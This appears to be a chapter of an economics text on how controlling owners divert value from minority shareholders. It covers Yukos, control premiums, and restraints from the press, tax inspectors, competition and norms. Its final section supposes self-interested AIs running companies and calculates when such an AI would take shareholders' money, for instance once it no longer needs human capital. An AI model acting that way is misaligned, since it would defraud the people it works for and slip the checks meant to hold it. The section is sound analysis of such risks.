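Economists mostly had to infer what controllers in Asia were doing from share prices, but events at the Russian oil company Yukos are easier to follow. Its controller, Mikhail Khodorkovsky, was notorious in the late 1990s for expropriating other shareholders, yet by 2002 he was running one of the most open companies in Russia. He kept control throughout and Russian courts remained weak, so neither a new owner nor strong law can explain the change.

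### A cheap purchase

Khodorkovsky began as an official of the Young Communist League, which had special business privileges in the last years of the Soviet Union. In 1988 he and his partners obtained a licence for a bank, Menatep, which handled money for state ministries. *Russian evolution* (Lanchner, 2002) describes how they won 78% of Yukos in December 1995 for $309 million. They lent the government $159 million in return for rights over 45% of the company. When the government did not repay, the rules required them to sell the shares and split any profit with the state. They sold the shares to their own shell company for $160.1 million, leaving only $1.1 million to split. Most of the other shares came from an auction, which they won by bidding $125,000 above the minimum of $150 million.

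*Yukos Oil* (Yousef-Martinek, Minder and Rabimov, 2003) puts the price at $400 million and quotes Khodorkovsky's defence that he was also taking on $3 billion of debt.

In *Russian privatization and corporate governance* (2000), Black, Reinier Kraakman and Anna Tarassova, who had supported mass privatisation, tried to explain its failure. They wrote that such a buyer could either make the company more valuable, which was difficult and uncertain, or steal the value it already had and send the money abroad, out of reach of any future Russian government. Yukos reported revenue of $8.60 per barrel of oil for 1996, about $4 less than it should have received, so Khodorkovsky was skimming more than 30 cents of every dollar. Meanwhile, Yukos left wages and taxes unpaid and did not reinvest in its oil fields. Black and his co-authors doubted that honest management could have earned him a fraction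 as much.

A dishonest buyer can outbid an honest one for a controlling stake. If a company is worth 100, an honest buyer will pay at most 60 for a 60% stake, but a buyer who expects to take half of the minority investors' 40 can pay up to 80.

### Squeezing out the other shareholders

Yukos was a holding company whose oil came from subsidiaries such as Yuganskneftegaz, Samaraneftegaz and Tomskneft, which had their own minority investors. Critics said the subsidiaries sold oil to offshore companies at well below market prices. The subsidiaries reported losses, and their shares lost value compared with those of Yukos. Analysts estimated that the practice cost the subsidiaries hundreds of millions of dollars up to 2000. Khodorkovsky denied it and blamed the losses on inefficient wells. Whatever the cause, the losses made the subsidiaries look almost worthless, which helped Yukos when it offered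 to swap its own shares for theirs.

In August 1998 Russia defaulted on its short-term debt, in which Menatep had invested nearly all its funds. Menatep then failed to repay $236 million it had borrowed from three foreign banks, and they took the 30.5% of Yukos it had pledged as security. Yukos owed nearly $3 billion and had not paid its workers for six months, and its output was falling by 15% a year.

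In March 1999 Yukos used its votes to authorise new share issues at three subsidiaries. These would have quadrupled the number of shares at Tomskneft, almost tripled it at Samaraneftegaz and more than doubled it at Yuganskneftegaz. A 25% stake in Tomskneft would have shrunk to 6.25%. The buyers were to be 13 offshore companies, paying with IOUs from other Yukos subsidiaries that would not fall due for four years. Yukos also obtained a court order that kept representatives of the American investor Kenneth Dart, who owned 12.9% of Yuganskneftegaz, out of a shareholder meeting. Yousef-Martinek and colleagues report that investors, who were fighting Yukos in the press, complained that it had moved meetings 300 miles away at the last minute.

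Dmitry Vasiliev, the head of Russia's securities regulator, began investigating. A Yukos vice president then accused him of slander in a complaint to the general prosecutor. Vasiliev could not compel evidence and had no help from the police, so he resigned rather than approve the share issues.

Yukos cancelled the planned share issues after Dart sold his shares and other investors accepted the swap. The threat also made the banks fear that Yukos would become an empty shell once the offshore companies owned most of the subsidiaries, so they sold their Yukos shares at a loss in the summer of 1999. Khodorkovsky bought back 61.7% of them, and Lanchner estimates that he probably paid less than half of what he had borrowed. By September 2002, a stake of that size, nearly 19% of Yukos, was worth about $3.8 billion.

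In Gomes's model, a controller avoids theft because it still has shares to sell and wants a good price for them. But while Khodorkovsky was buying shares in 1999, his bad reputation helped him, because investors' fear of him lowered the price he had to pay.

Khodorkovsky argued that he needed full control to replace Soviet-era managers and install new technology, and that investors like Dart were holding out for more than their shares were worth. Output recovered strongly once he had control, rising by 17.5% in 2001. But that justifies only combining the companies, not the prices, which Yukos itself may have pushed down.

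### The turn

Khodorkovsky had started to prepare for the change before the worst of the conflict. In December 1998, three months before the share issues, he asked the French oil services company Schlumberger to send him a team of senior executives. One of them, Michel Soublin, became chief financial officer within a month. Soublin eventually persuaded Khodorkovsky to settle with Dart and the others.

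After Yukos absorbed its subsidiaries in late 1999, Soublin introduced American accounting standards and redesigned the board so that outsiders held two thirds of the seats. A new charter required 75% of the votes plus one share to approve any new share issue. This gave minority investors little protection at first, because management still held more than 75%. Yukos hired PricewaterhouseCoopers as its auditor and began publishing quarterly accounts in 2001.

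In June 2001 shareholders approved Yukos's first dividend. For 2001 the company paid $506 million, or 14.6% of its profit, a lower payout ratio than the median Korean company's today. But Khodorkovsky and his partners were entitled to about $309 million of that, as much as they had paid for 78% of the company.

In June 2002 Khodorkovsky and his partners revealed that they owned 61% of Yukos. Khodorkovsky also controlled the 10% held by an employee pension fund and the 5% held by Yukos itself. Outside investors owned the remaining 24%. Few Russian companies had ever disclosed who really owned them.

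| | Yukos share price | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|
| July 1997 | $6 | Peak before the Russian crisis |
| June 1999 | $0.10 | After the threatened share issues |
| End of 2000 | $2 | After the first reforms |
| September 2002 | $9.01 | After dividends and disclosure of ownership |
| Summer 2003 | About $10 | Shortly before Khodorkovsky's arrest |

### Why he stopped

One reason to stop stripping assets was that the subsidiaries had few other shareholders left to take from. Suppose Yukos had owned 55% of a subsidiary, and Khodorkovsky's group had owned 61% of Yukos. The group would have had a claim on about 34% of the subsidiary's profits before the share swap and 61% afterwards. In the one-period model, with R at 1.3 and k at 60, this larger claim reduces the amount the group would steal from 33.8 to 12.4 of every 100.

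The timing also fits this explanation. Durnev and Guriev (2008) note in *The Resource Curse* that transparency improved once the group held most of the votes and the profits. Khodorkovsky said that Yukos decided to become "a substantial public company" after it had absorbed the subsidiaries. The change was slower where another large shareholder remained. The state still owned 36.8% of Eastern Oil, which Yukos controlled, and in 2001 it threatened to sue Yukos for stripping that company's assets. Khodorkovsky said that Yukos had bought the assets at a fair price, but Yukos sold them back.

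Complete ownership of the subsidiaries is only part of the explanation. Outsiders still owned a large part of Yukos itself, so the formula predicts less theft rather than none. Complete ownership also doesn't explain why Khodorkovsky went as far as hiring foreign directors and revealing what he owned.

The price of oil rose from about $10 a barrel in early 1999 to $28 in early 2000, while Yukos cut its production cost from $9.50 a barrel to $5.50. For an owner with a 61% stake, the formula predicts no theft once an investment of 100 returns at least 164. Money spent on new wells could easily have earned that much in 2000.

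But Khodorkovsky had sought Schlumberger's help before the price rose. Other Russian oil companies also benefited from the higher price, yet his two largest rivals, Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz, announced similar reforms only in the spring of 2002. Of the five listed Russian oil companies, only Yukos had a higher share price at the end of 2000 than at the beginning. Expensive oil also gives a controller more to steal, so it better explains how quickly Yukos recovered than why Khodorkovsky changed his conduct.

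Yukos may also have become more transparent to raise money from investors, although it could have managed with little outside capital, at least while oil stayed expensive. Soublin thought a company had to be publicly traded to obtain enough finance and attract talented people. Yukos planned to spend about $4 billion on fields in eastern Siberia and $2 billion on a pipeline to China. In 2001 it earned $3.47 billion, paid out $506 million and invested $944 million. That left about $2 billion, so three such years would have covered both projects.

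Khodorkovsky and his partners had more reason to care about Yukos's share price because they planned to list the company on the New York Stock Exchange by mid-2003 and sell 5% to 10% of their stake. Yukos shares traded at 6.7 times expected profits, so each dollar of annual profit they left in the company added $6.70 to its market value, of which $4.09 was theirs. They could instead steal that dollar every year, but nobody would pay them upfront for future thefts.

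If the controlling owners sold their whole stake, the $4.09 would be worth more to them than about four years of stealing. If they sold only 10% of it, the 41 cents they received immediately would make up for less than a year of theft. The planned sale therefore seems too small to explain the change, unless they expected to sell much more later or found that theft had become expensive. Putin's government had also reduced the benefit of theft in 2001 by cutting the taxes that companies avoided through transfer pricing, and it made transfer pricing illegal in the oil industry.

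Selling a large stake would have especially appealed to owners who feared losing the company. Aleksei Kondaurov, a member of parliament and former colleague of Khodorkovsky, told the *Los Angeles Times* in 2004 that selling 20% of the company to a Western firm would have made Khodorkovsky much more independent of the authorities. Western buyers want audited accounts, and the Russian government might hesitate to attack a company partly owned by Western investors. Khodorkovsky also wanted to buy oil assets abroad to spread the company's political risk. Kondaurov was an ally speaking after the event, so his account is weak evidence of what Khodorkovsky intended in 1999. But protection against the state helps explain why Yukos went to so much trouble to attract foreign investors when it did not urgently need capital.

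All of these motives probably played a part, but completing the takeover of the subsidiaries seems to best explain the timing. The prospect of selling shares, or exchanging them for political protection, better explains why Khodorkovsky went further than stopping the theft. None of these motives requires a change of heart, and Mark Mobius, a fund manager who owned Yukos shares, told Lanchner that "people change behavior only if it’s good for them".

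### The state takes the company

In April 2003 Yukos announced that it would buy Sibneft, another oil company, to create the fourth-largest oil producer in the world. By then Khodorkovsky was supporting politicians who opposed President Putin. That summer prosecutors arrested his partner Platon Lebedev on charges of fraud in a 1990s privatisation, and later in the year the authorities arrested Khodorkovsky.

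In December 2003 the tax ministry accused Yukos of hiding at least $5 billion in taxes, and the demands kept growing. By the company's own figures, its total tax burden was as follows.

| Year | Tax burden as a share of declared revenue |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 67% |
| 2001 | 105% |
| 2002 | 111% |
| 2003 | 83% |

Yukos could not survive tax bills that exceeded its revenue. *Stealing from Thieves* (Durnev and Fauver, 2008) describes how the state auctioned Yuganskneftegaz to an unknown company called Baikal Finance Group, which the state oil company Rosneft quickly took over. The state later sold the remaining assets to companies loyal to the government. The Council of Europe, the continent's main human rights organisation, called this a coordinated attack by the state and noted that competitors had faced much lower taxes. Khodorkovsky went to a prison camp in Siberia. Prosecutors brought new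 charges against him in February 2007, a few months before he could have applied for parole.

Yukos had been skimming and leaving taxes unpaid in the 1990s, so some of the state's tax claims may have had a basis. But the state acted only after Khodorkovsky had stopped the worst abuses and become a political rival. Minority investors who had bought shares at $9 or $10 then lost their money to the state.

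Yukos's side then fought the Russian government in courts and arbitration tribunals abroad. The government defended itself fiercely and won some of the cases, but *Taxation and Expropriation*, a law article on the destruction of the company, reports that Yukos's side had considerable success. The article concludes that the main purpose of the cases seems to have been to show how far the government had gone, with an overall settlement as a possible goal.

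### Hiding profits from the state

If openness helped make Yukos a target, other controllers might conclude that hiding is safer. In Durnev and Fauver's model of this idea, an owner hires a manager who may steal, and the state may then seize part of the remaining profit. The owner decides how closely to tie the manager's pay to the company's value. The state can't find what the manager has hidden, and it takes a larger fraction of a large profit than of a small one.

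Suppose a company earns 100 and its manager keeps whatever profit is hidden. A predatory state seizes a share of the visible profit that rises in proportion to that profit, from 48% when 60 is visible to 80% when all 100 is visible. A more restrained state seizes half that share.

| Visible profit | Owner keeps under a predatory state | Owner keeps under a restrained state |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 20 | 60 |
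| 80 | 28.8 | 54.4 |
| 60 | 31.2 | 45.6 |
| 40 | 27.2 | 33.6 |

If the state is restrained, the owner does best when the manager steals nothing. If the state is predatory, the owner chooses weak governance, because when the manager steals about 40 of the 100, the state takes much less of the rest and the owner ends up with more.

This depends on the state taking a larger fraction of larger profits. If it took half of any profit, the owner would keep 50 from a fully visible profit of 100, but only 30 if the manager stole 40. Durnev and Fauver defend their assumption by arguing that seizing most of a small company's profit could bankrupt it, which would bring bad publicity and leave nothing to take later.

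A controlling owner has even more reason to hide money than the owner in the model, because the controller keeps what is hidden. Minority investors may also prefer that the money be hidden, since they receive part of 31.2 instead of part of 20. Durnev and Fauver cite a 1996 paper by Bernard Black and Reinier Kraakman, who wrote that investors in Russia did not want their companies to report profits honestly, because corrupt officials often passed tax statements to the mafia and investors preferred the risk of theft by managers.

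To test the model, Durnev and Fauver used the CLSA, S&P and ISS ratings and a World Bank survey, which together cover more than 20,000 companies in over 85 countries. They scored governments on seven traits, including corruption, crime and the risk of seizure. Companies in countries with more predatory governments had lower ratings on average, even after Durnev and Fauver adjusted for growth, size, income and the strength of the law. In the survey, companies that complained more about taxes and corruption were less likely to have their accounts audited.

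However, when the seven traits were tested separately, corruption, crime and poor bureaucracy had a significant effect on ratings, but the risk of government seizure did not. Seizure risk and corruption tend to go together, so their effects are hard to separate, but the results could simply mean that companies are badly governed where officials are corrupt. They are weaker evidence that fear of seizure, in particular, makes controllers hide profits.

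Durnev and Guriev use oil prices to test the effect of that fear more directly. A high oil price makes an oil company a more tempting target for seizure. A separate study of 80 nationalisations between 1955 and 2003 found that governments with weak institutions were more likely to seize oil companies when prices were high. If controlling owners disclose less to protect themselves from seizure, oil companies should become less transparent as the price rises, but only where property rights are weak.

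"The Resource Curse: A Corporate Transparency Channel" compares 72 industries in 51 countries from 1990 to 2005. It finds that where property rights are weak, companies whose profits depend on the oil price become less transparent when oil is expensive. The pattern held after adjusting for permanent differences between countries and between industries, so general corruption alone cannot explain it. Transparency was measured indirectly, partly from signs that companies were smoothing their reported earnings, but this is still the best evidence that fear of the state makes companies disclose less. The finding complicates the case of Yukos, because expensive oil raised the reward for investing honestly but also made the company more attractive to seize.

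Corporate secrecy also has drawbacks. In *Property rights protection, corporate transparency, and growth*, Durnev, Errunza and Molchanov studied 59 industries in 69 countries. They found that where property rights were weak, industries that stood to benefit most from transparency invested less efficiently and grew more slowly than industries that needed it less.

### What other Russian controllers learned

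Before the arrests, other controlling owners seemed to be following Yukos's example. In 2002, Lukoil and Surgutneftegaz promised quarterly accounts, higher dividends, independent directors and foreign listings. This fits the idea that good conduct can spread when investors reward it, although high oil prices had also made higher dividends easier to afford. Some in the industry still used the old methods. Sibir Energy, registered in Britain, sued Sibneft after finding that its 50% share of a joint venture had shrunk to 1%.

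Transparency had made Khodorkovsky's fortune unusually large and visible. *The Role of Oligarchs in Russian Capitalism* (Guriev and Rachinsky 2006) lists his wealth as $24.4 billion. That was about twice the wealth of Sibneft's Roman Abramovich and more than four times that of Lukoil's Vagit Alekperov, although Lukoil's sales were three times those of Khodorkovsky's group. Part of the difference may reflect the size of each man's stake in his company.

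Investors seem to have concluded that openness was dangerous. Alexei Goriaev and Konstantin Sonin found that, when the state attacked Yukos, share prices fell more at transparent Russian companies than at secretive ones. In 2007 the fund manager William Browder, who had been one of Khodorkovsky's harshest critics, said that the threat of nationalisation was forcing companies to "go backward with their corporate governance". Before 2003 a Russian controlling owner could expect opening the books to raise the share price, but after the attack on Yukos the owner also had to consider that the state would read them.

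## What do the press, the tax office and social norms add?

Tax inspectors and journalists may protect minority investors without meaning to, although the Russian state used tax demands to take Yukos from its shareholders. Inspectors want the state's share of the profit and reporters want a story, and both can act without a vote at the shareholders' meeting. To find out whether they restrain controlling owners, economists have to compare how much these owners take from minority investors in many countries.

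### How to measure the value of control

The usual measure of the value of control is the premium over the market price that buyers pay for controlling blocks of shares. The working paper *Private Benefits of Control* (Dyck and Zingales, 2002) gives an example from Israel. In January 1999 the brothers Sami and Yuli Ofer bought 53% of Israel Corporation from the Eisenberg family for 508 shekels a share. Once the market knew who would control the company, the shares traded at 363. The Ofers therefore paid a 40% premium on 53% of the shares, which puts the value of control at about 21% of the company's equity.

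This premium understates private benefits if the new controller will run the company better. Suppose a company has 100 shares, worth 1 each under the old controller and 1.2 under the new one, and control is worth another 10 to either of them. The seller of a 30-share block will accept no less than 40, and the buyer will pay up to 46. If they settle on 43.8, which gives the seller about two thirds of the gains from trade, the buyer pays only 7.8 more than the block's new market value of 36, although control is worth 10. Dyck and Zingales estimated that sellers typically get about that share and adjusted the premiums accordingly. The correction raised the American estimate from 1.8% to 3.5% but barely changed the ranking of countries.

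Buyers might also overpay. If so, their own share prices should fall when they announce the purchase, but the shares of 125 listed buyers rose by a statistically insignificant 0.5% on average. The 14% average across 39 countries given earlier comes from the study's published version, which Claessens and Laeven (2006) reprint in *A Reader in International Corporate Finance*.

The method misses a founder's pride in the family name, since no buyer will pay for it. Other methods have their own gaps. Tatiana Nenova studied 18 countries by comparing the prices of shares with different numbers of votes. Her estimates were broadly similar to Dyck and Zingales's, but she valued control at 23% of equity in both Brazil and Australia, where they found 65% and 2%. In Brazil 59% of companies had two classes of shares, but in Australia only about 1% did, probably those whose controllers valued control most.

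Later estimates for the United States are also low. Albuquerque and Schroth, in *Quantifying private benefits of control from a structural model of block trades*, used a formal model of bargaining over share blocks that also explains why some blocks sell below the market price. An early version of the paper put private benefits at 2% to 4% of a company's equity. Albuquerque and Schroth found that taking private benefits wasted value, but that controllers created value in other ways.

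Court cases provide an estimate of what control is worth in companies whose shares don't trade on an exchange. American families who owe tax on a minority stake in such a company often argue with the tax authorities about how much less the stake is worth because it carries no control. The average discount was 16.72% across 106 minority stakes in cases decided between 1990 and 2021. At that discount, a share worth 100 to the controller was worth 83.28 to a minority investor, so control added 20.08% to the lower value. On a block of half the shares, that would be about 10% of the company's equity, well above the estimates for listed American companies.

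The discount was about 7 points larger in companies that ran a business than in those that did not, perhaps because a controller who also runs the business has more ways to divert money. But judges, not markets, set these figures after hearing arguments from both sides, and the families pay less tax if the court accepts a larger discount.

### What goes with cheap control?

Dyck and Zingales then looked for country features associated with low private benefits, testing them one at a time. The table gives the working paper's estimates, based on 412 sales. Each row shows how much the value of control falls, as a percentage of equity, when a country scores one standard deviation better on that feature.

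| Feature of the country | How they measured it | Fall in the value of control |
|---|---|---|
| Tax compliance | Survey of business conditions | 10.7 points |
| Accounting standards | Index of accounting quality | 8.0 points |
| Law enforcement | Rating of law and order | 6.8 points |
| Newspaper readership | Copies sold per inhabitant | 5.8 points |
| Competition between companies | Survey question on competition laws | 5.5 points |
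| Shareholder rights | La Porta and colleagues' score | 3.8 points |

Strong legal protection for employees was not associated with lower private benefits, although workers see a company's dealings from the inside. Workers may side with the controller against outside shareholders.

When Dyck and Zingales tested together the features that had each mattered on their own, only newspaper readership and tax compliance remained statistically significant. Differences between the companies and the deals alone explained 15% of the variation in the value of control. Adding shareholder rights and law enforcement raised this to 20%, and adding the non-legal features instead raised it to 23%.

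A comparison of 412 sales of controlling stakes in 39 countries is weak evidence that newspapers and tax inspectors restrain controlling owners more than judges do. All the sales in a country took place under the same courts, newspapers and tax office, so the comparison is effectively between 39 countries, not 412 sales. Countries with honest courts also tend to have good tax collection and many newspaper readers. If, for example, 34 of the 39 countries had either all three or none of them, only the other five could show which one mattered, and a single unusual country among those five could reverse the answer.

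The quality of the measurements also affects the result. Newspapers are easy to count, but a score from 0 to 6 captures shareholder rights only roughly. If strong courts and widely read newspapers tend to occur in the same countries, this difference in precision will lead a joint estimate to attribute some of the courts' effect to newspapers. Readership may also reflect education or wealth. Dyck and Zingales write in the published article that they cannot reliably establish which factor is more important. Their results do make it hard to defend a theory that considers only the law, but better evidence has to come from studies of each restraint separately.

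### Journalists and their readers

Bad publicity can deter a controller who would bear little of a fall in the share price. When news of the land sale lowers the cement company's share price, the minority investors bear most of the loss, but the family alone bears the embarrassment, however few shares it owns. If the sale would gain the family 28 and the family would pay 40 to avoid a newspaper story about it, the family will forgo the sale when it expects at least a 70% chance that the story will appear.

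Dyck and Zingales report that the shareholder activist Robert Monks failed to change the American retailer Sears through a shareholder vote. He then bought a full-page advertisement in the *Wall Street Journal* that named the company's directors and called them its "non-performing assets". The directors were so embarrassed that they made all the changes he had proposed. In Hong Kong, securities regulators' main sanction was to publish the names of companies that broke the listing rules.

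These examples could be exceptions. Dyck, Volchkova and Zingales (2008), in *The Corporate Governance Role of the Media*, tested the effect of publicity more systematically in Russia between 1999 and 2002. William Browder's investment fund, Hermitage, owned shares in Russian companies and encouraged foreign journalists to write about how controllers treated minority investors. Dyck and his colleagues found that Hermitage's lobbying increased coverage of abuses in British and American newspapers, and that companies were more likely to reverse an abuse these newspapers had covered.

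Coverage might not have caused the reversals, because journalists may prefer to write about the worst abuses, which companies might have had to reverse anyway. Dyck and his colleagues therefore used the list of companies whose shares Hermitage owned at the beginning of the period. Owning shares in a company gave the fund a reason to seek publicity for an abuse there, regardless of how bad the abuse was. Coverage still made a reversal more likely when they considered only the part explained by Hermitage's holdings.

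This is stronger evidence than the comparison of countries, because the companies shared the same courts and government. But if Hermitage also sued companies or complained to officials, those actions, rather than press coverage, may have caused some of the reversals.

Browder's campaigns seem to have worked partly by damaging the companies' reputations abroad and partly by forcing Russian regulators to act. A controller who wanted a New York listing or a Western partner had to care what readers of the *Financial Times* thought, even if no Russian court would punish him. The same article would have mattered much less to a controller with no business outside Russia. Such campaigns also need a press that is free to publish, and a family that owns the local newspaper or has friends in government can prevent that. In 2005 the Russian authorities refused to let Browder into the country.

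### The tax office as an unpaid auditor

Tax inspectors and minority investors both want to know how much a company really earned. A small shareholder will not pay for an investigation, because nearly all of the benefit would go to others. The tax office collects all of the extra tax, and it can legally demand documents and impose penalties. When a company sells to a related firm, tax rules commonly require the price that independent parties would have agreed on, which is also the price that minority investors would want.

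Desai, Dyck and Zingales developed this argument in *Theft and Taxes* (2007). Suppose the cement company earns 100, the tax rate is 20%, and the family secretly moves 50 to an offshore firm it owns. The company declares 50, pays 10 in tax and has 40 left for its shareholders, of which the minority investors, who own 70%, get 28. If inspectors then become strict enough that the family can hide only 10, the company declares 90, pays 18 in tax and has 72 left, of which the minority investors get 50.4. The company's tax bill and the value of its shares both rise by 80%. The family loses what the tax office and the minority investors gain, and its total falls from 62 to 31.6.

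A higher tax rate has the opposite effect. In the version of the one-period model where the controller takes money from profits, each unit left in the company brings the controller α. With a tax rate of t, it brings only α(1 − t), while stolen money escapes the tax. The controller therefore takes

S = k(1 − α(1 − t))

The table shows the result for a company that earns 100 and a family with a 30% stake.

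| | Taken at a 20% tax rate | Taken at a 30% tax rate | Tax collected at 20% | Tax collected at 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak protection (k = 60) | 45.6 | 47.4 | 10.9 | 15.8 |
| Almost no protection (k = 120) | 91.2 | 94.8 | 1.8 | 1.6 |

When theft is easy enough, a higher tax rate brings in less money because the company declares so little profit. Desai and colleagues found that, across countries, raising the corporate tax rate reduced revenue where corporate governance was weak. This suggests that controllers were diverting income, although companies can also respond to higher taxes by investing less or by hiding profits on behalf of all their shareholders.

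Desai and colleagues' evidence on enforcement comes mainly from Russia, where they report that companies and share prices responded to changes in tax enforcement much as the theory predicts. Russia is informative because diversion was large and enforcement changed quickly. The argument depends heavily on the state wanting a steady income from companies, as the later tax case against Yukos shows.

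The tax office also watches only for diversion that reduces tax revenue. If the cement company sells its land for 60 to a private firm that pays the same tax rate, the state can tax the missing profit later, when that firm sells the land. Inspectors therefore have little reason to object, even though the minority investors have lost 28. Issuing cheap new shares to the family doesn't reduce tax revenue either. Dyck and Zingales note that tax authorities should worry most about money that moves from companies that pay tax to firms that don't. An inspector is therefore more likely to catch the offshore trading firm than the land deal.

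Minority investors don't always gain when strict inspectors find hidden profits. If the company had hidden the 50 and shared it with all its shareholders, the minority investors would have received 63 in total, more than the 50.4 they get when it declares 90. Stricter enforcement raises the share price only if the controller was keeping most of what the company hid.

Differences in tax compliance between countries could reflect citizens' honesty rather than strict enforcement. Dyck and Zingales therefore controlled for answers to an international survey question on whether cheating on taxes can ever be justified. The answers had no significant effect on the value of control, and the effect of tax compliance remained. From this they concluded that enforcement was responsible. But people may not answer truthfully, so the test cannot fully separate controllers who obey the law out of honesty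 from those who fear punishment.

### Rival companies

Competition makes it harder to disguise tunneling. If ten companies sell cement in a region, the going price is well known, and a controlling family that sells cement to its own trading firm at half that price cannot easily defend the deal. A company that loses money to its controller may also go bankrupt if it has efficient rivals, while a monopoly could survive the same losses.

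Guadalupe and Pérez-González (2010), in *Competition and Private Benefits of Control*, studied 586 companies in 16 countries that had two classes of shares with different voting rights. They measured competition by how far government regulations restricted it. The premium for shares with more votes was less than half as large in the more competitive half of the sample. It also fell within countries as competition increased, so permanent differences between countries, such as legal tradition or religion, cannot explain the result.

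Competition made the most difference where the extra price was highest and where the rule of law was weak, which suggests that it can partly replace legal protection. But governments often deregulate as part of wider reforms, some of which may have protected shareholders directly.

According to the one-period formula, competition should make a controller take more, because it usually lowers the return R on the company's investments. But competition also makes theft harder to hide, which lowers k, and Guadalupe and Pérez-González's results suggest that this second effect usually outweighs the first. Competition can do little for minority investors in a company with no real rivals, or in one whose main asset has no obvious market price, such as a plot of land.

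### Norms where the law is weak

Some controllers may not take money from minority investors because they, or the people around them, think it would be wrong. The law professor John Coffee asked in a 2001 paper whether such norms matter. His main example was Scandinavia, where stock markets worked well even though the law gave investors few formal protections. Dyck and Zingales's figures fit his example. Control was worth 4% of equity on average in countries with Scandinavian law, compared with 6% in countries with English law and 21% in those with French law.

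Norms are hard to measure. Coffee proposed using the rate of violent crime to gauge how much people respect each other's rights. Dyck and Zingales found that control was worth more in countries with more violent crime, as he expected, but the effect was small and statistically insignificant. They also tested religion, which René Stulz and Rohan Williamson had used as a measure of culture. Private benefits were significantly higher in mainly Catholic countries and lower in mainly Protestant ones. But Protestant countries include most of Scandinavia and many countries with English law, so these differences may be due to law or wealth rather than religion.

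The best evidence for norms comes from the Scandinavian countries. After Dyck and Zingales adjusted for newspaper readership and tax compliance, these countries still had lower private benefits than countries with French law, but countries with English law no longer did. Norms could explain the Scandinavian difference, but so could anything else these few countries have in common, so the explanation remains a plausible guess.

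If norms restrain controllers, they probably work best when the controller belongs to the community that holds them. A family that lives near its cement works and marries into other business families would dislike being known for stealing. The same family might care much less about shareholders in a distant country, or about the neighbours of a company it has just bought abroad.

Sales to foreign buyers offer some indirect evidence. Dyck and Zingales found that buyers from countries with stronger shareholder rights than the target company's country paid about 2.6% less for control on average. Such buyers may have expected to take less from minority investors, either because they had learned different habits at home or because courts there could still punish them. An honest buyer can therefore lose a company to a less scrupulous one willing to pay more.

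## What is left of these restraints if the controller is an AI that needs no human capital?

Some writers on AI expect that AIs will eventually do nearly all the work in the economy, while people live on the income from what they own. *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (Beren, 2024) compares people in that future to a landowning aristocracy. They would still hold shares, land and data centres, but AIs would run the companies, which would put each owner in the position of the schoolteacher with her shares in the cement company.

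A family controls the cement company through its votes, but an AI could control it without any votes. Beren argues that investors already have little power over managers, who know the business better and care more about it. AIs would widen that gap, because they could think faster than their owners and would work in new industries that few people understood. Shareholders might keep every vote and still be unable to tell that the company had sold land worth 100 for 60. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel concludes in *Give AIs a stake in the future* that human shareholdings would matter only if AIs kept respecting today's contracts and property rights.

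Today's AI companies, by contrast, are run by people and depend heavily on outside capital. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion when it went public in November 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* reports that the company is unprofitable and has promised to spend some $900 billion on computing power and data centres. It therefore has strong reason to keep investors' good opinion. The restraints would weaken only if AIs ran companies that could fund their growth from their own earnings.

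These restraints also matter only if the AI is self-interested. An AI that cared about the people who owned its company would leave their money alone without any incentive, like the honest family in Gomes's model. Dwarkesh thinks it naive to count on every future AI loving humanity, and would rather make it profitable for AIs to obey the law. A critical reader of his essay replied that making AIs care about what people want is still an obviously good idea. People can try both, but incentives matter most if the attempt to make AIs care fails.

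### The controller's own stake

If people own all of the cement company's shares, the AI that runs it has a cash-flow stake of zero. In the one-period model with k at 60, the AI takes 60 of the company's 100, while a family with a 30% stake takes 36.6.

The shareholders could pay the AI with a 30% stake, but if courts and regulators could hardly punish it, it would take everything anyway, as a family would if theft cost nothing. Only a stake of at least 77% would stop it, which would leave the human shareholders with 23% or less.

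The formula also assumes that the controller cannot invest the stolen money as profitably as the company could. That is reasonable for a family with no other good business, but an AI might set up a firm of its own that earned the same return. Each unit it took would then bring it R, and each unit it left in the company would bring it αR, so it would take

S = kR(1 − α)

With a 30% stake and k at 60, this comes to 54.6 when R is 1.3 and 84 when R is 2. In the original formula a high return protects shareholders, but here it makes theft more attractive. A given stake would therefore restrain the AI less in a booming AI economy, unless the AI had no way to invest outside the company.

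### The need for human money

AIs would probably not stop needing human-owned capital all at once. Dwarkesh points out that people now own the factories, computers and power contracts, and that the first companies run mostly by AIs would grow faster by leasing these than by building their own.

Beren expects AIs' need for human investors' money to fade. In the Industrial Revolution, many industrialists started with a small loan, reinvested their profits and overtook the landowners within a century or two, although the landowners had begun with most of the capital. AIs could build up capital in the same way, because human owners could not capture everything that AIs produced. If people lost 1% of their share of the economy in each round of investment, they would still own about half of it after 69 rounds, but if they lost half their share each time, they would own less than 0.1% after ten.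 This would not be expropriation, and Beren thinks that people could become much richer even as their share shrank, but AIs would stop needing their money sooner.

If the AI can foresee the day it will no longer need human capital, that need restrains it only for a while, however patient it is. In the simple choice between taking 30 and keeping access to capital worth 5 a year, a family with a discount factor of 0.9 takes the money when ten years of access remain. An AI with a discount factor of 0.99 would wait until six years remained. Even an AI that valued next year's gains as much as today's would take the 30 once fewer than six years remained, because five years of access would bring it only 25.

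A self-sufficient AI might still want to sell shares to spread its risk, as the controllers in Gomes's model do. But by then the richest buyers could be other AIs, which might not judge the seller by how it had treated people.

### Dividends

A dividend protects a minority investor because the controlling owner cannot legally take the money back from her bank account. It would also protect her from an AI that cheated investors within the company but obeyed the law outside it. If the AI could take money from her account as easily as from the company's, the dividend would protect her only if she had already spent the money.

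The AI would also have less reason to pay dividends. If it never needed to sell shares to people, it would not need the good reputation that dividends can earn, and would pay them only if the law required it.

Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, compare ways of sharing the income from an economy run by AIs. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI and robots that can do all the work people do.) A basic income gives people money but almost no control over the companies that earn it. A state investment fund gives them some influence, since the state can vote as a shareholder. If people own shares directly, they can vote them and have a right to the dividends wherever the company moves. Trammell and Ho also mention giving minority shareholders a veto over certain changes in company policy. Like the rights investors have in cement companies today, these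 rights depend on somebody being able to enforce them.

### Outside scrutiny

Embarrassment is the restraint least likely to carry over to an AI controller. A family might give up 40 to keep a land sale out of the newspapers, but there is little reason to expect a self-interested AI to care about the story unless it drove away customers or attracted regulators' attention.

Tax inspectors would still want the state's share of the profits, so they would object when a company sold its cement too cheaply to an offshore firm. To catch an AI doing this, they would probably need trustworthy AIs of their own.

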